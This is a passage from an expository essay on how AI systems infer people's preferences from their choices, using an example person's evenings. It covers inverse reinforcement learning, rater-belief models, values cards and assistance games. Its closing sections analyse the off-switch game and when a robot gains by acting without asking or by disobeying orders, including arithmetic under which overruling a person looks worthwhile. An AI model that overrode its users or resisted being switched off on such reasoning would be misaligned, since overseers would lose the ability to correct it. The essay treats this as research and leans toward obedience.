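The predictor's error can also be measured in three ways. Best-response distance measures how much reward someone would lose by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. A stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, captures how much the choice probabilities implied by the two functions differ. The strictest is the largest error in the reward of any action. The table shows where Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks to zero.

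| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by acting on the inferred function | proved | conjectured |
| Difference in choice probabilities | impossible in general | conjectured |
| Largest error in any action's reward | impossible in general | proved |

For a no-regret learner facing the same choice repeatedly, the predictor can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she did last and 0 to everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting to maximise this reward function loses at most 1 more than the learner's regret. But the predictor learns little about her preferences this way, because it only copies her.

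The predictor cannot do better in general, because a no-regret learner need not explore. Suppose someone picks the same action every time. She would have no regret if that action were the only one worth anything, and also if all the actions were equally good. The predictor can't tell these cases apart, so in at least one of them its error continues at the same rate forever. This is a worst-case result, however. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer can recover the true rewards from learners who explore by choosing the option whose value could plausibly be highest given the evidence so far. Such a learner tries an inferior option more often the closer its value is to that of the best one. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tries, so the number of tries is evidence of the gap's size. They also proved that the less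 a learner explores, the less accurately anyone can estimate the rewards.

A Boltzmann learner gives every action some probability, so her less frequent choices carry information about how she ranks the alternatives. To exploit this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a predictor that calculates how often she has taken each action since the beginning, and infers the reward function that would produce those proportions. This is the pooling method that made Mara look indifferent. Their proof shows that its mistake eventually fades if the learner's estimates converge. Suppose Mara continues to work late on one evening in five:

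| Evenings observed | Share spent working late | Inferred β(R(late) − R(friends)) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 26% | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 20.6% | −1.35 |

The correct figure is −1.39, and 10,000 evenings is more than 27 years. A predictor that used only the most recent evenings would reach that figure much sooner, but it would need a way to detect when she had changed.

The two conjectures for Boltzmann learners concern how fast the error shrinks. At least when the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the proved result already implies that both averages shrink to zero, because if no action's reward is wrong by more than *e*, acting on the inferred function loses at most 2*e* and the KL divergence is at most 2β*e*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have not proved their proposed rate, which does not depend on how rarely the learner takes her least favourite action. The proved bound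 does depend on this, and it includes errors only after she has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are many.

### What the convergence assumption adds

The proof for Boltzmann learners splits the predictor's error into two parts. The first is the difference between how often the learner took each action and her average probability of taking it. This part shrinks as data accumulate, for the same reason that the proportion of heads in many coin tosses approaches one half. The second is the difference between her average probabilities and those that R\* would produce. This part shrinks only because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that her estimates, R̂, converge on R\*. So her actions are evidence about her estimates, and the proof relies on that assumption to get from her estimates to R\*.

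Without the assumption, a lasting overestimate of the value of working late would become part of the inferred reward, as it did in the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model. The assumption also makes the order of choices matter. If a woman used to see her friends and gradually began working every evening instead, the predictor would eventually infer that work was better for her. That may be right, but she may instead have judged correctly at first and become mistaken later.

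The method in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) has the more modest aim of recovering the differences between the learner's own estimates while she is still exploring, because an observer who never sees the rewards cannot identify the best option. The method is therefore useful for finding out what Mara thinks her evenings are worth, but anyone who wants to know their actual worth would still need a reason to trust her estimates.

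Humeans can naturally read R\* in all these models as how much a person will enjoy or be satisfied by an option, and R̂ as her forecast of this. The examples in the papers favour this reading. Chan and colleagues describe someone trying out different ways of arranging a desk, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are her favourite. The viewer wants to enjoy herself throughout. Her only mistake is a factual one about which films she will enjoy, and she corrects it by watching them. Giles and Chan add the case of a rater who does not yet understand the instructions. Their model represents all such learning as changes in one set of numbers, so it does not distinguish learning what an action leads to from learning how good the result is.

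On the evaluative reading, R\* is what an option is really worth, and R̂ is the person's judgment of its worth. Experience can plausibly improve such judgments. Someone who has never had a close friend may not understand what is good about friendship until she has one. But the models also assume that after every choice the learner receives either R\* itself or a random payout that averages out to it. Mara receives a feeling of satisfaction after a late evening, and on the evaluative account that feeling can be misleading too. If flattery makes her late evenings feel better than they are worth by 2, she can learn perfectly from her feelings and still estimate their worth as R\* + 2, so the theorems would apply to how her evenings feel rather than to what they are worth.

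The original story of Mara also fits these models badly. She knew the ordinary facts from the start, and in the version where she gets the job, it is just as she had pictured it. If her feelings about the job were also what she expected, a surprising reward can't explain why she changed her mind.

### Raters who are wrong about what they saw

A person's ratings can also be misleading because she does not know what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example from early work on human feedback. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could credit the reward to grasping, as the raters intended.

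Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and assume that the rater attaches a fixed reward to each feature. Her rating is the sum of the rewards for the features she believes are present, while the true value is the sum for those that are actually present. Suppose a rater gives +1 to a program that she thinks is valid and safe, and −4 to one that she thinks is valid but has a security flaw. Developers who know these beliefs can infer that she values validity at 1 and a security flaw at −5. If the first program had a security flaw that she missed, its value by her own standards was −4, although she rated it +1.

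This method depends on her noticing a flaw at least once. If she never does, her ratings don't show how much she minds flaws, and developers could infer a reward function that favours flaws. Lang and Forré proved that developers can recover the true values of all possible behaviour if, roughly, the features she believes she sees across the examples vary enough to cover every combination that can actually occur. This holds even if she misreads some examples, provided that developers know how she misreads them.

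Nobody has a full list of the features a rater cares about. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as a substitute. To imitate the rater's beliefs, developers might instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training, in the hope that it would overlook the same things the rater does. Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary idea and have not tested it.

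In this framework, raters can only make factual errors, because the rewards they attach to features are fixed and the framework includes no standard by which those rewards could be wrong. A rater who saw the security flaw but wrongly judged it unimportant would simply have a different reward function, and the method would recover it accurately.

Lang and Forré mention, for another purpose, a way of describing behaviour that would allow for evaluative error. It uses a single feature, goodness, and the rater's belief about how much goodness is present can differ from how much there is. They set this description aside because developers could not specify it without already knowing the true values they want to infer. Models of factual error avoid this circularity because developers can often check, for example, whether a program has a security flaw without knowing how much anyone should mind.

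### Changing one's mind without a new experience

Evaluative theorists think that people also correct their judgments through argument and reflection. Suppose Mara wants her colleagues' deference because it seems to show respect for her. A friend remarks that they would defer to anyone in her post. Mara already knew this, but had never connected it with her reason for wanting their deference. She decides that their deference is worth much less than she had thought, and leaves work at six the next day.

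A bandit learner could not change in this way. In a typical model, she tries option *a*, receives a reward *r*, and moves her estimate part of the way towards it:

new R̂(a) = R̂(a) + η(r − R̂(a))

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly she learns. Between one evening and the next there is no *r*, so R̂ stays the same. The usual Bayesian model of learning does not help much either. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so an argument built entirely from familiar facts would not change her probabilities.

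A model of learning by reflection would need several things that the models above lack:

- **A record of what she considered.** It would include the arguments, comparisons and examples she came across as well as the options she tried. An observer with only a list of her evenings would see a sudden change with no apparent cause.
- **A rule for how a consideration changes R̂.** The rule would have to allow for someone who has not yet worked out everything that follows from what she knows, and it might change her estimate of options she has never tried.
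- **A measure of how strongly the consideration supports the change.** This has to be separate from how strongly it moved her, or a clever advertisement would count as learning. Mara's behaviour could reveal how much weight she gave an argument, but not whether the argument deserved it.
- **The possibility of getting worse.** People can argue themselves into mistakes, so the model could not simply assume that R̂ converges on R\*. It would have to specify the conditions under which reflection tends to help.

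The two accounts differ on the third requirement. A Humean who follows Sinhababu would say that Mara could reason from the friend's remark to no longer wanting deference only if she wanted it as a means to something else, such as respect. The measure of support would then concern whether deference is a sign of respect, which is a question of fact. An evaluative theorist also needs a measure of how well an argument supports a conclusion about what is worth having for its own sake.

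*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) brings reflection into reward learning without modelling it in this detail. It uses a language model to lead people through a dialogue about how an AI system should behave, so that they can refine their views. The method is based on research suggesting that people often don't have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar questions, and form them by reflecting on trade-offs and other perspectives. The paper describes this as turning latent values into concrete preferences. A Humean can accept that description, because a person may need to think before she knows how her existing desires apply to a new case. An evaluative theorist would add that the dialogue might show that some of her latent values are mistaken. Her final answer is better evidence of her considered judgment than her first, but it is still evidence of R̂.

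*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard called reflective endorsement, which measures how far a person still supports a whole course of events when she looks back on it with the preferences she has at the end. By this standard, Mara would endorse her late evenings if asked after the first 100, and would probably reject the same evenings if asked after 200. The proposal allows the result to depend on when she is asked, so it does not need to assume that her estimates converge on anything. But it gives no reason to think that her verdict after 200 evenings is more accurate than the earlier one. By this measure alone, it would also make no difference whether a good argument or mere habit had changed her preferences. The paper leaves open how designers should elicit or infer a person's endorsement, and which parts of her past they should treat as open to revision.

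## Inferring the reasons behind choices, and predicting choices not yet seen

Suppose during Mara's first period, her firm offers her a year at a small office abroad, with no prestige but harder work than anything she has done before. Her assistant has a reward function that fits her first 100 evenings and scores working late 1.39 higher than an evening with friends. The function has no value for a year abroad, and one can't be derived from its values for the two kinds of evening. Mara will probably decline if she worked late for the prestige, but she may well accept if she did it because she likes difficult problems. Either reason could have led her to work late on 80 of the 100 evenings.

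*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the value generalisation problem, which is that a person's behaviour can reveal how she values only the outcomes she has had a chance to pursue or avoid. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had to run away from one. Statistical inference can sometimes supply what behaviour doesn't reveal, as when Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. But this takes data from many similar cases, which are scarce for highly personal decisions and don't exist for events that have never happened. The problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had a chance to react to.

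Both accounts of motivation offer a way to predict new choices from past ones. A Humean can look for the basic desires behind the past choices and work out what those desires imply for a new option. An evaluative theorist can look for what the person saw as good in the options she chose, or what she took to be a reason for choosing them, and ask whether the new option has it too.

### From one desire to another

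De Font-Reaulx thinks AI systems could infer preferences they haven't observed from a person's other values, because people want many things only as means to something else. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably values, such as good health.

In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An observer can infer that she values being vaccinated and, if she believes that the vaccine works, that she values not having flu. The inference also works in the other direction. Someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and trusts the vaccine can predict that she will value being vaccinated, even if she has never had the opportunity. The general formula is

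V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value a person gives to an outcome *o* for its own sake, and the xᵢ are other outcomes that *o* affects. Impact is the difference in expected value that *o* makes through each of them:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact is −2 − (−5) = 3, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change her risk. De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should concern what *o* would cause, as in causal decision theory. Otherwise the good health of careful people, who tend to be vaccinated, might be counted as an effect of the vaccine. The sum should also include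 only the immediate effects of *o*, because V(x) already includes the value of whatever *x* leads to.

He argues that IRL researchers have overlooked this structure because they confuse reward with value. In his terms, the reward r is what an outcome is worth in itself, and the value V also includes the worth of what it leads to. People choose according to V. An IRL program given Miriam's vaccination as data might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then misdescribe her psychology and have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function has a similar limitation, because it can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and avoiding flu but can't represent that she wants the first for the sake of the second.

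I think this criticism is too strong. Researchers usually define the IRL problem to include the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the states include having flu, the program can attach the reward to avoiding it. But attaching the reward to the vaccination would often fit Miriam's behaviour equally well, and the two reward functions predict different choices. If a pill prevented flu just as well and hurt less, someone who wanted to avoid flu would take it, while someone who found vaccination rewarding would still have the injection. De Font-Reaulx himself thinks models of what leads to what could bring the missing structure into IRL.

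His proposal is Humean. He treats values as psychological facts and says readers may substitute "desire" for "value". He also quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. The r terms represent the desires at which such explanations stop. A model can therefore include a person's reasons for wanting things, and use them to predict new choices, without including any judgment of what is worth wanting for its own sake. So finding this kind of structure in people's values would not favour the evaluative account.

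The formula would make definite predictions about Mara. Suppose she values the promotion at 340 and thinks that each late evening raises her chance of getting it by one percentage point. A late evening is then worth 3.4 to her, and a weekend course that she thought would raise her chance by two points would be worth 6.8. She could be wrong about the percentage points, just as de Font-Reaulx's smoker is wrong to think that smoking hardly affects his health. But if she wants the promotion for its own sake, the value of 340 could not be mistaken under the model.

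How much the method can predict depends on how many basic desires people have. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but his examples include burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. If someone values each of these for its own sake, each needs its own r, which an observer can't calculate from her other desires. His paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, so whether the method predicts new choices better than a plain reward function remains untested.

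### Loyalty, achievement and their weights

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so a model must represent how someone arrives at her preferences to predict how they will extend to new options. To form preferences, people rely heavily on "thick" evaluative concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which describe something and evaluate it at the same time. Calling a friend loyal, for instance, both describes how she behaves and praises her for it. "Better" is a thin concept because it evaluates without describing.

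They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each concept scores or ranks the options.
2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these results into an overall ranking. How it does so can depend on the context, and it may leave some options unranked.
3. **Decide.** A final procedure selects an action that fits the ranking, at least approximately.

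Suppose Mara judges her evenings by achievement and loyalty. Working late scores 4 for achievement and 0 for loyalty, while an ordinary evening with friends scores 0 and 3. If she gives achievement a weight of 0.8 and loyalty a weight of 0.6, working late is worth 3.2 and seeing her friends is worth 1.8. With β = 1, she works late about 80 per cent of the time. Then a friend goes into hospital and asks for company. A visit scores 8 for loyalty, which makes it worth 4.8, so the chance that Mara works late falls to 17 per cent. A reward function with a single number for all evenings with friends would still put that chance at 80 per cent.

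But other weights fit her first 100 evenings just as well. If Mara gives achievement a weight of 0.35 and loyalty no weight, working late is still ahead by 1.4. She would then leave her friend alone in hospital four times in five. To tell which weights are right, an observer would need to see choices in which loyalty was at stake to different degrees, or ask her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about people's concepts. They suggest using large language models, which have learned from human writing how people apply words like "loyal", as one component of a more structured model.

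The second stage can also use constraints instead of weights. If Mara treats loyalty as a constraint, she seeks as much achievement as she can get without letting down a friend in need, so she would always go to the hospital. She also need not think through all three stages every evening, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people often act from habit. When she acts from habit, the model can still be used to explain why the habit makes sense given her values, but it doesn't describe her actual thoughts.

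In this model, Mara could be mistaken in two ways. She might misapply a concept, for example by thinking she is being loyal to her team when she is only covering for a lazy manager. Or she might give achievement too much weight, which an evaluative theorist would call an evaluative error. But the model describes how people decide, and has no term for the weight achievement ought to have. A Humean can use the same model and interpret the weights as the strengths of Mara's desires to achieve things and to be loyal. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, someone who simply desires to be honest still needs a concept of honesty to act on that desire. They propose the three-stage model but do not test its predictions against those of a reward model.

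### Are these concepts just features?

One objection is that the three stages amount to a utility function with well-chosen features. A reward function of the kind Abbeel and Ng used, a weighted sum of features, makes exactly the same prediction about the hospital if the features are achievement and loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this objection has much merit, but they give two reasons for resisting it.

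One is their doubt that people can always rank their options, as a utility function assumes. The other is that applying an evaluative concept can take a lot of thought. For example, one has to compare a research paper with what is already known in its field to judge whether it is novel, and work out what someone was trying to do to judge whether an action helped them.

The point about complexity doesn't answer the objection, because a feature can be the result of a long calculation. A program could work out whether an action was helpful, and a utility function could use the result like any other number. People who cannot rank their options are a problem for a utility function, but Mara can rank hers in the hospital case. The better prediction in that case came from using the concept of loyalty, which an ordinary reward function can also use.

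### Learning a value system from behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that treats values as features in this way. The designers first choose a list of values. The program then learns a separate reward function for each value from experts' ratings of how much more one course of action promotes that value than another. This reward function represents what the value means in practice, called its grounding. Finally, the program uses maximum entropy IRL to infer from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives to each value.

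In their example, a driver can take a congested route through the city or a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient.

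Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two environments. In one, a firefighter balanced professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against saving as many lives as possible. In the other, drivers chose routes through a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, according to how much they cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For the firefighters, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The learned model also matched each simulated firefighter's real preferences on more than 99 per cent of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences. A good firefighter would avoid many of these sequences, so the method did more than copy the behaviour it observed.

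The learned models also reproduced the drivers' routes, but some of the inferred weights were wrong. One driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that saved time also tended to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. On a different network, they could lead to different ones. Suppose a new road was equally comfortable and saved four units of fuel, but took one more unit of time. The real driver would avoid it because she gives no weight to fuel. The model would predict that she takes it, since 0.15 × 4 is greater than 0.45 × 1.

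The simulated agents chose by weighted sums of the values on the list, as the method assumes, and the program had access to their complete policies rather than a limited sample of behaviour. The experiments therefore show that the method can find this structure where it exists. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to test the hypothesis that this structure represents people's decisions well enough. The accuracy figures compare the learned model only with the agents' true preferences, so they don't show whether the method predicts better than a plain reward function.

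The method has little capacity to represent mistakes about value. It assumes that everyone shares roughly the same grounding and differs only in the weights. If Mara thought that staying to help her team was an act of loyalty and the experts did not, the program could infer that she cared little about loyalty. It would not represent the disagreement about what loyalty is or assess who was right. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to groups, with one grounding for the whole society and different weights for each cluster of agents with similar preferences. If two clusters disagree about how much achievement matters, this approach gives them different weights and cannot treat either cluster's weights as mistaken.

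### Asking people what they pay attention to

Since different reasons can lead to the same choices, researchers might do better to ask people about their reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did so in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, using a format they call a values card. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough to talk, but only intimacy is a value in this sense. A values card lists what a person pays attention to when choosing by a particular value. Two people who both say they value honesty might have different cards, one about admitting the limits of one's evidence and the other about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

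The researchers recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl wants advice about having an abortion, a parent wants help with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used on January 6th. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI system should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot might ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by this value themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. It used the answers to write a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

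GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether those people had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, for instance because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links on which a majority had agreed, with only one small cycle.

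This method allows for someone's stated value to be mistaken or incomplete. Mara's first card might be about looking for moments when colleagues defer to her. She might later accept a wiser card about moments when people rely on her, because being relied on was what had mattered about deference, and her friends rely on her too. An evaluative theorist can say that she has corrected a judgment, while a Humean can say she has discovered that she wanted deference only as a sign of something else. In the study, however, a majority vote decided whether a change was a gain in wisdom, and majorities can be wrong. GPT-4 had also written the stories to make each change seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the votes.

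The most common value among women who had considered an abortion rose to the top of the ranking as more votes came in, which suggests that the votes reflected relevant experience. This is only one case, though, and people who have faced a decision do not always judge it well. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same proportion thought their own value had ended up in a fair position relative to its neighbours. But they had been able to edit their cards, so we would expect them to recognise themselves in them, and their approval does not show that the cards describe how they actually choose.

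Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the cards applied beyond the question that had prompted them. They showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use for the question they had picked. Participants selected 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the others, which suggests that the cards apply to more than one situation. But the program chose which cards to show partly by how closely they resembled the participant's own, so it may have removed many that would not have fitted. Participants were also deciding what values a chatbot should use. The check did not involve predicting anyone's choices, so it leaves open whether a values card would predict them better than a reward function.

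### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, a position paper by Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), groups values cards with several other proposals as "thick models of value". Such models restrict what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. They might require that a value be more than a means to something else, come from grappling with real moral situations, or improve on an earlier value. Klingefjord and Lowe also worked on the paper, so its support for values cards is not independent.

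Edelman and colleagues contrast thick models with both preferentist models, which rank options without recording why, and values written as ordinary text. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might reason that giving the answers would help her pass, that refusing would help her learn, or that explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instruction alone doesn't settle which is right. Preferences leave out even more. Edelman and colleagues give an example that could be about Mara, in which someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in a preferentist model whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. Her reason would matter for predicting how she would behave at a firm where everyone went home at six.

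Edelman and colleagues also want models to distinguish improvements in someone's values from mere drift. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, a person might come to see both as parts of respecting the person she is talking to, and so understand when to put one before the other. On this approach, her earlier values could have contained errors or omissions. Edelman and colleagues expect thick models to generalise better, because the justification for a value can apply in situations where nobody has yet made a choice. But they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and say it is an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide AI agents as users would want.

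Restricting what counts as a value could even make predictions worse. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from addictions, passing fads and social pressure, but all of these affect what people do. If Mara stays late because her manager notices who leaves first, a model that filters out social pressure may predict when she stays late less accurately than a plain reward function. It may still be better at predicting when she would endorse staying late on reflection. Researchers who claim that a model generalises well should therefore say whether it predicts what people will do or what they would endorse.

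### Reasons made up afterwards

People may invent their stated reasons after they have acted, which is a problem for any method that relies on those reasons. Mara may stay at her desk because she feels anxious about leaving first, but say she values achievement because that sounds better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that, on some psychological theories, reasons do not usually cause people's actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, so reasons remain useful to an AI system meant to find a justified basis for what people do and act on that basis.

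Klingefjord and colleagues try to reduce the problem by asking about choices people have actually made and what they noticed at the time. They think people find it harder to claim a value they have never lived by if they must describe what choosing by it involves. This may help when people answer with slogans, but people can also misremember what they noticed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues discuss the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive most moral judgments. They answer that their model only has to reproduce the results of people's decisions, not describe how people reach them.

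The reply about justification is reasonable if the aim is to help someone act well, but it does not help with prediction. A reason that Mara made up could justify her late evenings very well without indicating whether she will visit her friend in hospital. Some invented reasons may become predictive later, because people like to live up to what they have said about themselves.

Researchers could test this directly. They would ask people for their reasons and record their choices, then use the same data to fit three models:

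- a plain reward function with one number for each familiar option;
- a reward function whose features are concepts such as loyalty, with weights inferred from the choices;
- a model with the same concepts, but with weights that also take account of the reasons people gave.

They would then compare the models' predictions for kinds of choice that the participants had not faced. If the second model predicted better than the first, the concepts would have helped. If the third predicted no better than the second, the stated reasons would have added nothing, as one would expect if people had made them up. None of the studies described here made this comparison with real people, and better predictions would not show that the stated reasons were good.

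## Serving, informing or correcting: how an assistant should use what it infers

An assistant that predicts Mara's evenings well still has to decide what to do for her. Suppose it has inferred from the first 100 evenings that she favours late work over company by 1.39. If prestige is a basic desire of hers, the assistant can serve that desire by keeping her evenings clear, or it can correct her factual beliefs, for instance by telling her that the firm has promised the post to someone else. It might also weaken the desire by showing her vivid pictures of her friends at dinner without her, but on Sinhababu's version of the Humean account, this would change what she wants without correcting anything.

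If the pattern reflects Mara's judgment about what prestige is worth, the assistant can also help by offering considerations. It could point out, as the friend did, that Mara's colleagues would defer to anyone in the post, and let her decide how much that matters. Humeans can welcome such remarks about things Mara wants only as means, and Smith can also welcome them about things she wants for their own sake.

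People who evaluate chatbots have already had to take a position on this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, deducts 7 points from a chatbot that says nothing about a user's factual mistake, and 3 points for subtle tactics that steer a user away from a value she has stated, such as unsolicited counterarguments. This scoring suits the Humean account of basic desires. On the evaluative account, it would sometimes penalise real help, since a good friend may raise a consideration that nobody asked for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, allows for more kinds of help, noting that people naturally refine their values through reflection and dialogue. It counts a change in a user's value judgments as a distortion if the chatbot caused it and the user does not endorse it, or if it conflicts with her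 "authentic values". An evaluative theorist would say that even an authentic value can be mistaken.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant tries to maximise the person's reward but is uncertain what it is, and treats her behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot does not know U, the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

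If she allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the robot only when the action would have been bad for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that was certain of U would learn nothing from her decision, and would have no reason to wait if she might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about her preferences and on the assumption that she chooses effectively in accordance with them.

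In this second condition, the model assumes that she knows her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that she cannot write her utility function down correctly, but in their model she still chooses according to U itself, with at most some random error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the reward parameters and the robot does not. The assistive bandit drops this assumption, but only for people who learn from payouts. On the evaluative account, Mara chooses by her estimate R̂, and these games do not allow for a lasting gap between R̂ and R\*. This is less of a problem for Humeans who take the reward to be whatever she wants, though she may still be wrong about what an action will cause.

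### When deferring is worth more than acting

Suppose Mara's assistant could decline a friend's invitation so that she can finish a report. From what it has inferred, it gives a probability of 0.9 that declining is worth +1 to her and 0.1 that it is worth −1. If the assistant declines without asking, the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If it asks, her verdict is right with probability *q* in either case. The assistant gains 1 if declining is good and she allows it, loses 1 if declining is bad and she allows it anyway, and gets 0 if she refuses. The expected value of deferring is therefore

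0.9*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.1

On this arithmetic, deferring beats acting only if *q*, the probability that Mara is right, exceeds 0.9. Deferring is worth 0.85 if she is right 95 per cent of the time, but 0.7 if she is right 80 per cent of the time. More generally, if the assistant gives a probability *p* of at least one half that the action is good, deferring beats acting by *q* − *p*, so the assistant should defer if Mara is more likely to be right than it is. For a Boltzmann-rational person deciding about an action worth +1 or −1, *q* reaches 0.9 when β is about 2.2.

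The threshold also depends on the stakes. If declining might end one of Mara's friendships, so that the bad outcome is worth −10, acting unasked is worth −0.1 and asking is worth 1.9*q* − 1. Asking is then better than both acting unasked and doing nothing when *q* exceeds about 0.53.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car that would be wrong to defer to its passenger, an unaccompanied toddler on the way to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of when to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes more generally that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

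The two accounts give different reasons why *q* might be low. If the assistant aims to give Mara what she wants, she is wrong only when she is misinformed or slips, so *q* will often be high. If it aims to do what is worthwhile, she can also be wrong when she is informed and attentive, so *q* may be lower. On the arithmetic alone, the evaluative account could therefore seem to justify overruling people.

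### What obedience costs

Milli and colleagues study a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to infer how much weight she gives to each feature of her options, and then either obeys or takes the action that its estimate ranks highest. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if she always gives the order that is best for her. The more erratic her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn from her.

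Mara asks for late work four evenings in five. If her evenings out are slips, a robot that had learned her reward function would arrange late work every time and leave her better off by an average of 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28 an evening. But if late work is really worth 1 less than company, the same disobedience leaves her worse off by an average of 0.2 an evening. The robot can improve on her orders by applying her own valuation more consistently than she does, but it cannot find out that the valuation is mistaken. The theorem therefore does not show that robots can know better than people what is worthwhile.

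The robot's model also needs to include the features that matter. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than the obedient one. If Mara goes out whenever a friend has a birthday and her assistant has no record of birthdays, it may treat those evenings as slips and cancel the ones she cares about most.

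Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been its only evidence. If it has the right features, the weights that best fit an order would nearly always lead it to follow that order. If they often would not, the robot is probably missing features and should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not harm the others. It would not detect a lasting evaluative error that changed only Mara's weights, since some set of weights would still explain her orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

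### Why this does not license overriding people

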